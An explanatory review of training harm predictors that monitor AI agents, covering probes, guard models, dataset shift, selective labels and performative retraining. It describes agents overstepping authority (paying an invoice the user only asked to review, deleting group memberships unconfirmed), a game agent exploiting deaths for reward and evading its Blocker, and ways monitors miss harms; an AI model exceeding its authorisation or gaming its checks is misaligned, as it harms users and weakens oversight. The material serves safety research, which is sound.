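# Predicting harm from few labels in a changed environment: training harm predictors and testing them for overfitting

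## What a harm predictor does and how its data fall short

A harm predictor is a learned model that uses the record of what an AI agent or a robot has done so far to estimate how likely it is that harm will follow. Operators use one to block an action before it happens, to call in a person, or to choose which finished runs to review. The monitored system may be a language model that uses software tools, a robot arm, or a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement learning, meaning by trial and error on a reward signal. In all of these settings, the main problem is the data. Harmful runs are rare, so there are few to learn from, logs have gaps, and the predictor is usually used in a setting that differs from the one its training data came from.

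The definitions in this section use an invented example. An insurance company gives an office agent, built on a language model, access to its customer files and email. An employee asks the agent to help an outside broker prepare for a renewal meeting. The agent opens the customer's file, writes a one-page summary and emails it to the broker. Staff open such files all day, writing summaries is the agent's job, and the company writes to this broker every week. But the summary includes two lines about medical claims in the customer's file, which the broker has no right to see. The email looks like ordinary business correspondence, so only someone who knows what was in the file and what the broker may see can tell that harm occurred.

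Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, describe a similar case. A user asks an agent to reconcile an invoice, and the agent pays it. The vendor and amount are correct, but the user had authorised only a review. They call this unsafe tool use, as opposed to harmful content, which a reader can find directly in the words of a request or an action.

### Scores, horizons and alarms

The trajectory is the ordered record of the run. It contains the employee's request, the agent's calls to the file and email tools, what those tools returned, and the text the agent wrote. The environment is whatever produces trajectories, which here means the tasks, the tools, the users and the agent itself. For a robot, it also includes the physics. So a company that switches the agent to a newer language model has changed the environment, even if every tool and customer stays the same.

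The predictor maps a whole or partial trajectory to a score. It might give the insurance run 0.05 after the agent opens the file, 0.2 once the medical lines appear in the summary, and 0.7 when the agent addresses the email to an outsider. A score can help prevent harm only if it arrives before the email is sent, so much of the work concerns partial trajectories, or prefixes. A prefix often doesn't show whether harm will follow. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) cut simulated agent runs at key decision points and had a language model label each prefix safe, unsafe or "potential unsafe". The last label was for prefixes with real risk but no explicit harmful intent, and about 30% of their 75,180 examples received it.

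The prediction horizon is how far ahead the score forecasts harm. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures it in actions. If the agent is about to take action *t*, a forecast at horizon *h* concerns action *t* + *h* − 1, so horizon 1 is the action the agent is about to take. When the office agent is about to write its summary, the email that follows is at horizon 2. Other researchers predict whether any harm will occur within the next *k* steps, which is a different and usually easier target, so horizons from two papers may not be comparable.

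The company needs a threshold to turn scores into alarms. Suppose staff review 1,000 past runs and find 20 harmful ones, a base rate of 2%. With the threshold at 0.5, the predictor flags 15 of the 20, so its recall is 75%. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless runs, a false alarm rate of 5%. Lowering the threshold can raise both figures but cannot reduce either. AUC describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. A predictor can have a high AUC and still do badly at the threshold its operators picked.

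Accuracy is a poor measure here because most runs are harmless. The predictor above is right on 946 runs out of 1,000, while a predictor that never raises an alarm is right on 980. Zhao and colleagues found the same problem when they tested how well seven models forecast risk in recorded office workflows and simulated household tasks. For several of the models, recall of risky actions dropped sharply beyond horizon 1, but overall accuracy stayed fairly steady because most of the recorded actions were harmless. Some models with lower accuracy maintained their recall better.

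### Probes, guard models and world models

Three designs recur in the literature on harm predictors. One is the probe, a small classifier, often linear, that takes a larger model's internal activations as input. Fitting a probe takes little compute. Jiao and Anderson's linear probe, for example, has about a millionth as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning of the larger model.

A guard model is a separate language model trained to label inputs, outputs or whole trajectories as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are well-known examples, designed mainly for moderating chat.

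A world model predicts what will happen after an action. Early world models let reinforcement learning agents practise on simulated trajectories. *SafePred* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer, using a language model to forecast the risks of a proposed action so that the agent can change course before acting.

The choice of design matters for cases like the broker's email. Jiao and Anderson collected pairs of trajectories with identical messages and an identical final action, differing only in information missing from the description of the tool the agent called. The output scores of three guard models ranked the unsafe member of a pair higher no more often than chance, but a linear direction in the guards' own activations ranked the pairs correctly up to 94% of the time. The guards' activations therefore contained information that their labels did not reflect. The direction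 came from other pairs of the same very specific type, so the result gives some reason to try a probe on the insurance case but doesn't show that one would work there.

### Three kinds of shift

Shift is any difference in distribution between the training data and the data the predictor is used on. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sorted out the confused terminology and gave definitions that are still useful. Here, *x* is the predictor's input and *y* is the label, harmful or harmless.

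In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes while P(*y* | *x*), the chance of harm given a particular record, stays the same. This can happen, for example, when the insurer moves its agent to a department that keeps its files as scanned letters. The same harm can also look quite different from one record to another. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *UniGuard* that an intent to leak protected data may appear as a direct request, as a tool call deep inside a trajectory, or as a disclosure by one agent in a group of several.

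The base rate P(*y*) can change while P(*x* | *y*) stays the same, which is called prior probability shift. For example, harmful runs might look as they always did but fall from one run in 50 to one in 1,000. Recall and the false alarm rate would not change, since each concerns only one class, but a smaller share of alarms would be real. At one in 50, 15 of the predictor's 64 alarms were real, or 23%. At one in 1,000, the same predictor would produce 5,070 alarms over 100,000 runs, and 75 of them would be real, or about 1.5%.

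The rules can also change, so that the same behaviour becomes harmful. This is called concept shift, where P(*y* | *x*) changes while P(*x*) stays the same. For example, if a new privacy rule forbids sending home addresses to brokers, an email that was routine last year is now a violation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered this the hardest of the three shifts. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), human annotators judged one set of images under five content policies, and the share judged unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. A predictor would therefore need the policy as well as the image to determine the label.

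Real cases don't fit these definitions exactly. The 2012 paper reserves prior probability shift for problems in which the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, whereas in the insurance case the agent's behaviour causes the harm. A new deployment also tends to bring several changes at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered it impossible, at the time, to solve problems in which both the inputs and their relation to the label change. Recent guard models face such combined changes. In tests by Pham and colleagues, a guard specialised for agent trajectories led on a trajectory benchmark but did worse where it had to apply a written policy. A guard specialised for policy violations did well on one policy benchmark but failed on the trajectories. The guards' scores also became unreliable. For every public guard they tested, the average gap between confidence and accuracy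 exceeded 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar format.

### Three senses of overfitting

A model overfits when its performance depends on peculiarities of the training examples, environments or labels and disappears outside them. People use the word "overfitting" for problems that need different tests.

Overfitting to examples is what textbooks mean by overfitting. A flexible model trained on only 20 harmful runs can memorise them, down to the customers' names, and will then fail on the next harmful run from the same office.

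A predictor overfits to environments when it relies on something that holds throughout the training environments but has nothing to do with harm. Suppose most of the insurer's harmful runs came from a single branch, whose emails all end with the same footer. The footer then predicts the label, even for new runs from that branch, but it is useless anywhere else. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) finds this danger in classifiers of malicious prompts, which people often train on a mix of public datasets. Some of those datasets are entirely malicious and others entirely benign, so a classifier can predict the labels of their prompts by recognizing which dataset each prompt came from.

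A predictor that overfits to a labelling policy has learned one set of rulings about what counts as harm. Piao and colleagues found that image guards were "heavily overfitted to the seen policy" and that their performance fell steeply under policies they had not seen. *SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, reports that putting new rules in a guard's prompt does not guarantee that its judgement will change, because guards with fixed rules often learn a shortcut from surface patterns to labels. The team trained a guard on the same content under widened, narrowed and exempted rules, and its accuracy under changed policies reached 74%, compared with 65% for a general model.

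Models can also learn patterns specific to the people who produced the data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) examined three language-understanding datasets in which a few crowdworkers had produced most of the examples. Models could recognise the prolific workers, and they often failed on examples from workers absent from training. Those workers wrote text as well as labels, so the comparison with harm labelling is only approximate. The paper's advice to include test examples from annotators who did not contribute to the training data still applies.

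The usual check for overfitting is a random split, in which a developer shuffles the labelled runs, trains on perhaps 80% of them and tests on the rest. This exposes a model that has memorised its examples, but only if all prefixes of a run stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise memorising also raises the test score. The split cannot expose the other two problems, because both sides include runs from the branch with the footer and the same staff labelled both sides by the same rules. A predictor that relies on the footer or has learned the staff's rulings therefore still scores well. In Fomin's experiments, a probe's AUC fell from 0.996 under repeated random splits to 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training.

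### Two early harm predictors

The idea of training a separate model to predict harm developed in reinforcement learning, on simple games. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) addressed a defect in deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the future reward of each available action. Once an agent using such a network learns to avoid catastrophes, they disappear from its recent experience. The network then loses what it had learned about avoiding them, and the agent repeats them.

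Their remedy was a "fear model" that estimates the probability of catastrophe within the next *k* steps. After each catastrophe, the program stores the preceding *k* states in a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode in a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from the two buffers. When the agent updates its estimate for an action leading to state *s′*, the program subtracts λ*F*(*s′*) from the target value, where *F* is the fear model's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters danger states with probability at most ε, the penalty lowers average return by at most λε. Because danger states are much rarer in play than in training, the fear model's raw output overstates how often catastrophe follows.

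The method clearly beat the plain network on two toy problems. It also earned more reward on three Atari games, but in one of them, Seaquest, catastrophes were about as frequent as before. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a horizon of 5 steps worked on some runs and failed on others. On the failed runs, the fear model raised its estimate only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole, so the researchers lengthened the horizon to 20 steps. They labelled each lost life as a catastrophe, so the method needs harms that someone can recognise after the fact, and some of those harms have to happen. Each fear model was used in the game it had learned from, so it is still unknown whether one would work in a new game or level.

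Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, aimed to prevent all catastrophes, even while the agent was learning. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of an Atari game and blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate those decisions and took over once it did well on a held-out part of the same data. In Pong, the researchers defined a catastrophe as the paddle coming near the bottom of the screen, and 120 labelled catastrophes, about one in every 166 observations, were enough to train the Blocker. After the Blocker took over, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused no catastrophes. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for causing them. Changing the agent changes the environment, so the Blocker did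 transfer successfully, though the harm it had to predict depended only on the paddle's position.

Road Runner was harder. Deaths on the first level fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but never reached zero. An early Blocker stopped working after 16 million frames. The agent could replay a high-scoring part of the level by dying at the right moment, and it found a way to do so at the very top of the screen. That position looked unlike the others, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to stop it there. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker. This cut the death rate by a factor of 20, so bad labels had caused at least part of the problem.

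Saunders and colleagues acknowledged several unsolved problems. The agent's behaviour shifts as it learns, a Blocker that is reliable in one region of a game may fail in an unvisited region, and some dangers appear only on later levels. Both early methods used data from a single game at a time. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, instead split the environments themselves into training and test sets. Labels were also slow to collect. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues calculated that if attempts had been that rare from the start, a person would have needed 110 days to collect the same 120 examples.

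## Defining the harm and finding what the records leave out

In Pong, Saunders and colleagues could define a catastrophe by the paddle's position. No such rule exists for the insurer's email, so someone has to write down what counts as harm before training starts. That definition determines which runs become harmful examples and how many there are.

### What the label refers to

The insurer could wait until the broker has received the medical lines before calling a run harmful, or call it harmful as soon as the agent drafts an email containing them. A received email is easy to verify, but such events are few and come late. Counting a rise in risk, such as the draft, as harm produces more examples, but someone has to judge what might have followed in each one. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 agent trajectories, allows both. Its harm label gives the main "realized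 or clearly intended consequence" of the agent's failure. In one unsafe trajectory, an agent sets a patient's COVID-19 status to positive without the required verification, and the system's reply contains a conflicting negative test. The trajectory is labelled as physical and health harm, although nobody falls ill in it.

A label can also apply to a single step or to a whole trajectory. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRACE* for judging whole trajectories, because every step can look safe while the sequence is dangerous. The insurance run is an example. But a single label for the whole trajectory doesn't show when the danger began. If a developer splits a harmful run into prefixes and labels each one harmful, then just opening a customer's file becomes a harmful example, even though hundreds of harmless runs start the same way. Labelling each step would avoid this but require much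 more annotation, and ATBench has no step labels.

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard were designed for chat, and with their standard prompts they judge only the last message of a trajectory. When Li and colleagues ran guards on ATBench, one version of Llama Guard caught 3.8% of the unsafe trajectories and Qwen3Guard caught 0.4%. AgentDoG, a guard trained on trajectories, caught 88.9%, though about 41% of the trajectories it flagged were safe. The chat guards' narrow prompts probably explain part of the gap.

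The label also depends on whose behaviour it describes. Suppose a user asks an agent to steal passwords and the agent refuses. Li and colleagues count this run as safe because they judge the agent's conduct. Llama Guard can be prompted to check either the user's messages or the agent's, and the request is unsafe even though the refusal is safe.

The same trajectory can therefore be labeled safe in one benchmark and unsafe in another. In one ATBench example, a user wants a background summary of a product manager. The agent opens her profile page, and the tool's output includes a note that the user's credentials have also gone to an external backup. The agent declines to use the output and stops, so Li and colleagues label the run safe. If the note is true, a benchmark that labels runs by their outcomes would have to label this one unsafe, because the credentials have already leaked.

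Rules also differ between deployments, so in *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to choose the applicable policy from a library before judging. Even a single benchmark can have several labelling standards. Hong and colleagues, for example, used the one they call "loose" when they tested on ASSEBench, another collection of agent trajectories.

These differences make scores hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real. Their guard scored 99.4% on ATBench and 62.8% on OpenAgentSafety, another agent benchmark. Some of that drop may come from different definitions of harm, harder cases or a different base rate. Scores can also differ on the same benchmark. The language model GPT-5.4 scored 96.8% on ATBench in Jiang and colleagues' tests and 76.7% in those of Li and colleagues. The cause is unclear,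 but the two groups may have given the model different instructions.

### How ATBench gets its labels

ATBench assigns each trajectory its label before generating it. A planner receives some candidate tools, a source of risk (from 8 categories), a way for the agent to fail (from 14) and a resulting harm (from 10). It writes a blueprint that specifies the user's task, the steps, the point where the risk enters and whether the agent will handle it safely. Other components then write the user's request, the tool calls, the simulated results and the agent's replies.

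Li and colleagues build safe and unsafe versions from the same skeleton. In the unsafe version the agent fails, and in the safe version either the risk is absent or the agent handles it. Because both versions share a task, a predictor cannot separate them by topic alone.

Some trajectories have a delayed trigger, where a later episode exploits what an earlier one set up. In one, an agent creates a support group in a help-desk system, which is harmless at the time, and receives the group's identifier. Later the user asks the agent to remove someone from the group and unassign that person's tickets. The agent reuses the identifier without asking for confirmation, deletes the membership and queues 14 active tickets for unassignment.

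Automatic rules then checked that each tool existed and that its arguments were complete, and a language model checked that the story was plausible and fit its labels. Finally, two of five graduate students from the research team reviewed each of the 1,000 trajectories, and a third settled disagreements. The students changed 5 safe/unsafe verdicts and 165 of the finer labels, which left 503 safe trajectories and 497 unsafe ones.

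Reviewers changed five of the 1,000 verdicts, which may make the verdicts look more certain than they are. The reviewers checked whether an existing label had enough support, which is an easier test to pass than whether people labelling from scratch would agree. When three annotators independently labelled 50 unsafe trajectories, they matched the final labels for risk source and for harm 85% of the time, and for the type of failure 67% of the time. That study included no safe trajectories, so it did not test agreement on whether a trajectory was safe or unsafe.

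Synthetic trajectories cannot show how often harm occurs. Half of the trajectories in ATBench are unsafe because its designers chose that proportion. Synthetic trajectories also cannot show that deployed agents fail in these ways, since a model wrote both the agent's mistake and the tool's response to it. A scripted mistake might contain hints that a real one lacks.

There is some evidence that the data are still useful. Three graduate students rated a sample for realism and gave it an average of 4.09 out of 5. They gave lower marks to the users' requests, which tended to pack all the background into one message. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on 2,000 new trajectories from the same generator. Its accuracy on R-Judge, which they describe as a benchmark of real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. Some of what the model learned therefore carried over, but they still warn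 against assuming that the generated data have the same distribution as records from deployed agents.

### Harm compared with what would have happened

Some bad outcomes would have happened anyway. If a colleague had already sent the broker the same medical lines, the agent's email would still break the rule but might leave the customer no worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparison with a default action, such as doing nothing. In context *x*, if action *a* led to outcome *y*, its harm is

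*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*<sub>default</sub> = *y\** | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max{0, *U*(default, *x*, *y\**) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)},

where the sum runs over the outcomes *y\** that the default might have produced and *U* measures how well off the person is. The maximum keeps only the cases in which the person would have done better under the default, so benefits to some people cannot cancel harm to others.

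"Counterfactual Harm" uses as its main example a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive, so a predictor trained on deaths would give both the same score. But the first drug has a harm of zero because it kills no one, while the second has a harm of 0.1 because half of the people it kills would have lived without it.

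That 0.1 assumes that the drug is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who would have died. Without that assumption, the survival figures fit any harm from 0 to 0.2. No trial can check the assumption directly, because no trial can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Harm also depends on the default chosen for comparison. The insurance agent caused harm compared with sending no email, but it may have caused none compared with an employee who would have copied the same two lines.

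Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as high an expected utility and less expected harm. They call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the context, the action and the actual outcome. They also prove that if the person's welfare depends on outcomes, and the agent has at least two options besides the default, then maximising any factual objective leads to strictly harmful actions under some distributional shift, even after retraining in the new environment. Maximising utility minus a multiple of the counterfactual harm never leads to strictly harmful actions.

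A model of doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, illustrates the theorem. Before the environment changes, an agent that penalises variation in patients' results picks lower and less harmful doses. But after a shift in which untreated patients' results vary widely and higher doses reduce that variation, the same agent picks a dose with more harm and less benefit than the dose that maximises the average effect.

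The theorem concerns agents that choose actions, not classifiers that score runs, and it shows only that a bad shift exists, not that one is likely. It is relevant to a harm predictor when the predictor's score is part of an agent's objective, as in the fear penalty of Lipton and colleagues. A penalty learned from recorded outcomes seems to be a factual objective, so it probably has the same weakness. The definition of harm is also disputed. Under a rival account, an action is harmful if it leaves the person below a default level of welfare and any other available action would have done better. Richens and colleagues object that this account sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful and is impractical to compute for most machine learning models.

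### When reviewers stop the run

Human reviewers create a similar gap in the records when they stop a run, because nobody learns how it would have ended. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies this gap in bail decisions, where a court that detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned for trial.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes would end in harm if nobody stepped in. Reviewers stop 150 episodes, including 80 of those 100. If stopping an episode always prevents the harm, the remaining 850 contain 20 harms. The recorded harm rate among those 850 is 2.4%, while the rate across all 1,000 would be 10% without reviewers.

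Training on these records can lower every score and also teach the predictor that the most dangerous-looking episodes are the safest. Suppose 155 of the episodes involve emailing customer data to an outside address. Reviewers stop 150 of them and let through five that are plainly harmless, so all 20 recorded harms come from the other 845 episodes. The recorded harm rate is then zero for emailing customer data outside and 2.4% for everything else, although 80 of the 155 emailing episodes, or 52%, would have ended in harm without review. Dropping the stopped episodes from the data, instead of recording them as harmless, reduces the number of misleading examples from 155 to five.

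Test scores mislead for the same reason. A predictor that flags 18 of the 20 recorded harms and none of the 80 prevented ones has a measured recall of 90% but a true recall of 18%. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy computed from observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most.

Records can still show whether a model or a human decision-maker was right in some cases. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that made very small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that a loan officer approved, the company could check whether the borrower repaid. It couldn't check the loans that the model would have approved but an officer refused, because they had no repayment records.

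This makes it possible to put limits on the missing outcomes. In the example, anywhere from none to all of the 150 stopped episodes could have ended in harm, so the harm rate without reviewers lies between 2% and 17%. Suppose a new predictor would allow 50 of those 150 episodes and misses 5 of the 20 recorded harms. It would miss between 5 and 55 harms in total. The width of this range, 50, is the number of episodes that the reviewers stopped but the predictor would allow. D'Amour describes a way to narrow the range by combining records from two groups of decision-makers in a randomised trial.

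### What it takes to fill the gap

Getting a single figure instead of a range requires assumptions about the stopped episodes. One common method weights each observed episode by one divided by its chance of being observed. Liu and colleagues explain that this works only if the record includes everything relevant that the reviewers acted on, and every kind of episode had some chance of going ahead. If the insurer's log contains addresses but not the text of the emails, the first condition fails. Each of the five harmless emails would represent 31, and the estimated harm among all 155 would still be zero. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) addresses cases where the second condition fails. Where reviewers always step in, a model trained on observed outcomes can only extrapolate from different cases.

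Another remedy treats the reviewers' decisions as labels wherever they consistently agree. If they agreed on all 150 stopped episodes, this would produce 150 harmful labels, 80 of them correct and 70 wrong. That is much better than teaching the predictor that such emails are safe, but it assumes that reviewers who agree are right, when they may instead share a mistaken belief. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a mix of observed outcomes and consistent decisions in simulations modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline. The mix gave the best results in every case except the method's failure mode.

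Differences between reviewers can also help. The contraction method of Lakkaraju and colleagues starts with the cases that the most lenient reviewer allowed. The analyst removes the cases the predictor scores as riskiest until the share still allowed matches a stricter reviewer's, then compares the harm in the remaining cases with the harm in those the stricter reviewer allowed. All the outcomes needed are on record, but the comparison is fair only if the reviewers received similar cases. Contraction can evaluate a predictor but doesn't help train one. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the differences between reviewers for training, treating the choice of reviewer as an instrumental variable. The choice must affect the decision and have no other connection with the outcome.

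If the reviewers saw things that the log lacks, the analyst may have to settle for a range rather than a single estimate. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) derives such ranges from limits the analyst places on how far the stopped cases could differ from the rest, so the ranges are only as trustworthy as those limits. With software agents, a developer has an option that courts and lenders lack, which is to run a stopped episode to its end in a copy of the environment, provided the copy behaves like the original.

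### When the predictor changes its own data

Once a predictor is in use, its alarms determine which outcomes go unrecorded. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome it was about. In their example, a bank expects a borrower to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A harm predictor usually makes the predicted outcome less likely, because acting on a good alarm prevents the harm.

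The natural response is to keep retraining on new data. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears while a model with parameters θ is in use. Each round of retraining picks the parameters θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> with the lowest average loss on D(θ<sub>*t*</sub>). A model with parameters θ is performatively stable if retraining on D(θ) returns the same model.

Repeated retraining can settle on a score that understates the danger of not intervening. Suppose one kind of episode ends in harm 50% of the time when nobody steps in. Staff step in with a probability equal to the predictor's score *s*, and doing so prevents 80% of the harm that would otherwise occur. The recorded harm rate is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.8*s*). Starting from a score of 50%, retraining gives 30%, then 38%, then about 35%, and it settles near 36%. That figure is accurate while staff respond to the score,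 but the risk when nobody steps in is still 50%.

With a fixed threshold, the scores may never settle. Suppose staff step in on all episodes that score above 40% and no others. They act on every episode that scores 50%, so recorded harm falls to 10%. Retraining lowers the score to 10%, staff stop acting, and harm returns to 50%. The next retraining raises the score to 50% again, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes the last condition as sensitivity that is small relative to the curvature of the loss. A hard threshold violates this condition because a tiny change in a score near 40% can change what happens to every episode of that kind.

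Accuracy after deployment is therefore a poor guide to whether a predictor helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can remain accurate while its use causes harm, and that a decline in its ability to separate the two classes may indicate benefit. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated a medical predictor whose true performance stayed constant while clinicians acted on more of its alarms. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, measured recall was about 40% below its true value and measured precision was about 65% below its true value.

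Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much harm the extra treatment prevented. This requires an accurate causal model of the treatment's effect, and they assume that the predictor influences clinicians only through its alarms. Their method handles just one prediction per patient, so it would have to be extended to agents that a monitor scores at every step. Withholding the score from randomly chosen patients would give a cleaner measurement but leave those patients without its protection.

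*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) proposes predicting what would happen if no predictor were in use. Under the paper's causal assumptions, that target stays the same through retraining. In the example above, the score would remain at 50%. Estimating it requires some data from before deployment, though, and recent data of that kind may not exist. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) had this problem when they built the fourth version of SPARRA, a score that forecasts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*). The third version had been in use since 2012–13, covered almost the whole population and was available to family doctors. The fourth version was trained on admissions from 2016 to 2018, so a patient who stayed out of hospital may have been at low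 risk, or may have had a doctor who saw the old score and acted on it.

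## Training with few harmful examples

Suppose the insurer has defined harm, repaired its records as far as it can, and ended up with five confirmed harmful runs and 1,750 harmless ones. It could train a classifier on all of them, write artificial harmful runs to add to the five, or train only on the harmless runs and flag whatever looks different. Researchers have had some success with each approach, though mostly on different tasks.

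### A few harmful runs and many harmless ones

When few runs are harmful, minimising average error, like maximising accuracy, favours calling every run harmless. Class weighting counteracts this by counting errors on the rare class more heavily. The usual formula gives each example a weight of *N*/(2*n*), where *N* is the total number of examples and *n* is the number in that example's class. With 5 harmful runs out of 1,755, each harmful run has a weight of 175.5 and each harmless run has a weight of about 0.5, so the two classes have equal total weight.

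The insurer could also balance the classes by keeping only five of the harmless runs. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared the two options on two tasks. Probes on the language model Gemma-2-9b learned to recognise spam emails, and probes on Llama-3.3-70B learned to recognise dishonest answers, using a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict the answers it gives without pressure. In a typical case, the user's boss insists on the wrong completion date for the Eiffel Tower, and the model has to agree or object.

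With 1 to 10 positive examples, the probes did better when trained on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) than on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Averaged over the five best probe designs, AUC rose by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, and recall at a 1% false alarm rate rose by 0.093 on spam and 0.034 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUC gain disappeared on spam and shrank to 0.007 on honesty.

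Much of the gain probably comes from ruling out features that match the harm labels by chance. If the model's activations were 8,192 independent yes-or-no features, each a coin flip unrelated to harm, about 16 of them would perfectly separate five harmful runs from five harmless ones by luck. A probe couldn't distinguish these from a real sign of harm. With 1,750 harmless runs, practically none would separate the groups. But extra harmless runs can't rule out a coincidence such as the branch footer if hardly any of them came from that branch.

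The advantage mostly disappeared when Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the same spam probes on text messages instead of emails. With 1 to 10 positives, training on all the negatives raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. With 50 to 150 positives, it lowered AUC by 0.011 and recall by 0.059. This is probably because the extra emails taught the probes what ordinary email looks like, which helps little with text messages.

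Developers usually choose a model's settings with a validation set, labelled data that they hold back from training. Someone with three harmful runs can't spare any, so Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed their main settings without one. But they averaged over the five designs with the highest AUC, presumably ranked on the test data, and a developer would have to pick a design without knowing that ranking. They tested on equal numbers of positives and negatives, so their results don't directly show what share of alarms would be real when positives are rare. They also acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model.

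### Why a small probe needs fewer labels

A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 weights, one for each dimension of the activations, plus a constant. That is tiny beside the model's 70 billion parameters, but it is still far more than the number of labelled examples, so many different sets of weights would fit the training data perfectly. Regularisation chooses among them by penalising large weights. Tyagi and Heimersheim's linear probes minimise

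½‖θ‖² + *C* Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* log(1 + exp(−*y<sub>i</sub>*(θ·*a<sub>i</sub>* + *b*))),

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the activation vector for example *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is +1 for a positive and −1 for a negative, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the class weight, θ holds the probe's weights and *b* is the constant. The number *C* sets how much fitting the data matters compared with keeping the weights small, and they used *C* = 1. With this penalty, the best θ is always a weighted sum of the training activations. Ten examples therefore leave ten numbers to find, plus the constant, even though θ has 8,192 entries.

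The larger model stays frozen while the probe trains. It has already learned to represent much about text, perhaps including the difference between a medical detail and a policy number, so the probe only has to find the direction in the activations that distinguishes harmful examples. If the activations don't represent the harm, more labels won't help. Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that probes on larger models tended to need fewer positives, though the trend across models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters was uneven.

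### Writing harmful examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new spam emails from the 1 to 10 real ones. It generated at most five at a time, with all the existing examples in its prompt and instructions to vary the structure. Doubling the set this way raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average for the five best probe designs, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. But enlarging the set 10 or 20 times made performance worse, especially when there were very few real emails. The probes seemed to overfit to the generator's style, and some generated emails were very similar to one another. The best amount also depended on the probe design. Averaged over all 13 designs, tripling the set worked best.

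Training can also start without any real examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o to train probes to detect high-stakes interactions, those in which the text suggests that significant harm could follow. This category is broader than harm, since a question about an overdose is high-stakes even if the answer is excellent.

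When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for examples, the results relied too much on particular words. So they had it invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then write messages for each pair in varying tones, lengths, styles and languages. They also removed examples containing the most misleading words. These precautions only partly worked. A classifier that just counts words still labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly, helped by words such as "crisis" in the high-stakes messages and "delightful" in the low-stakes ones.

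They then tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical reports, records of tool use and social media posts about mental health. The average AUC was 0.916. But at a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model they tried as a monitor caught 55%. If those rates held at the insurer, where 20 runs in 1,000 are harmful, the probe would catch about nine of them and raise about ten false alarms.

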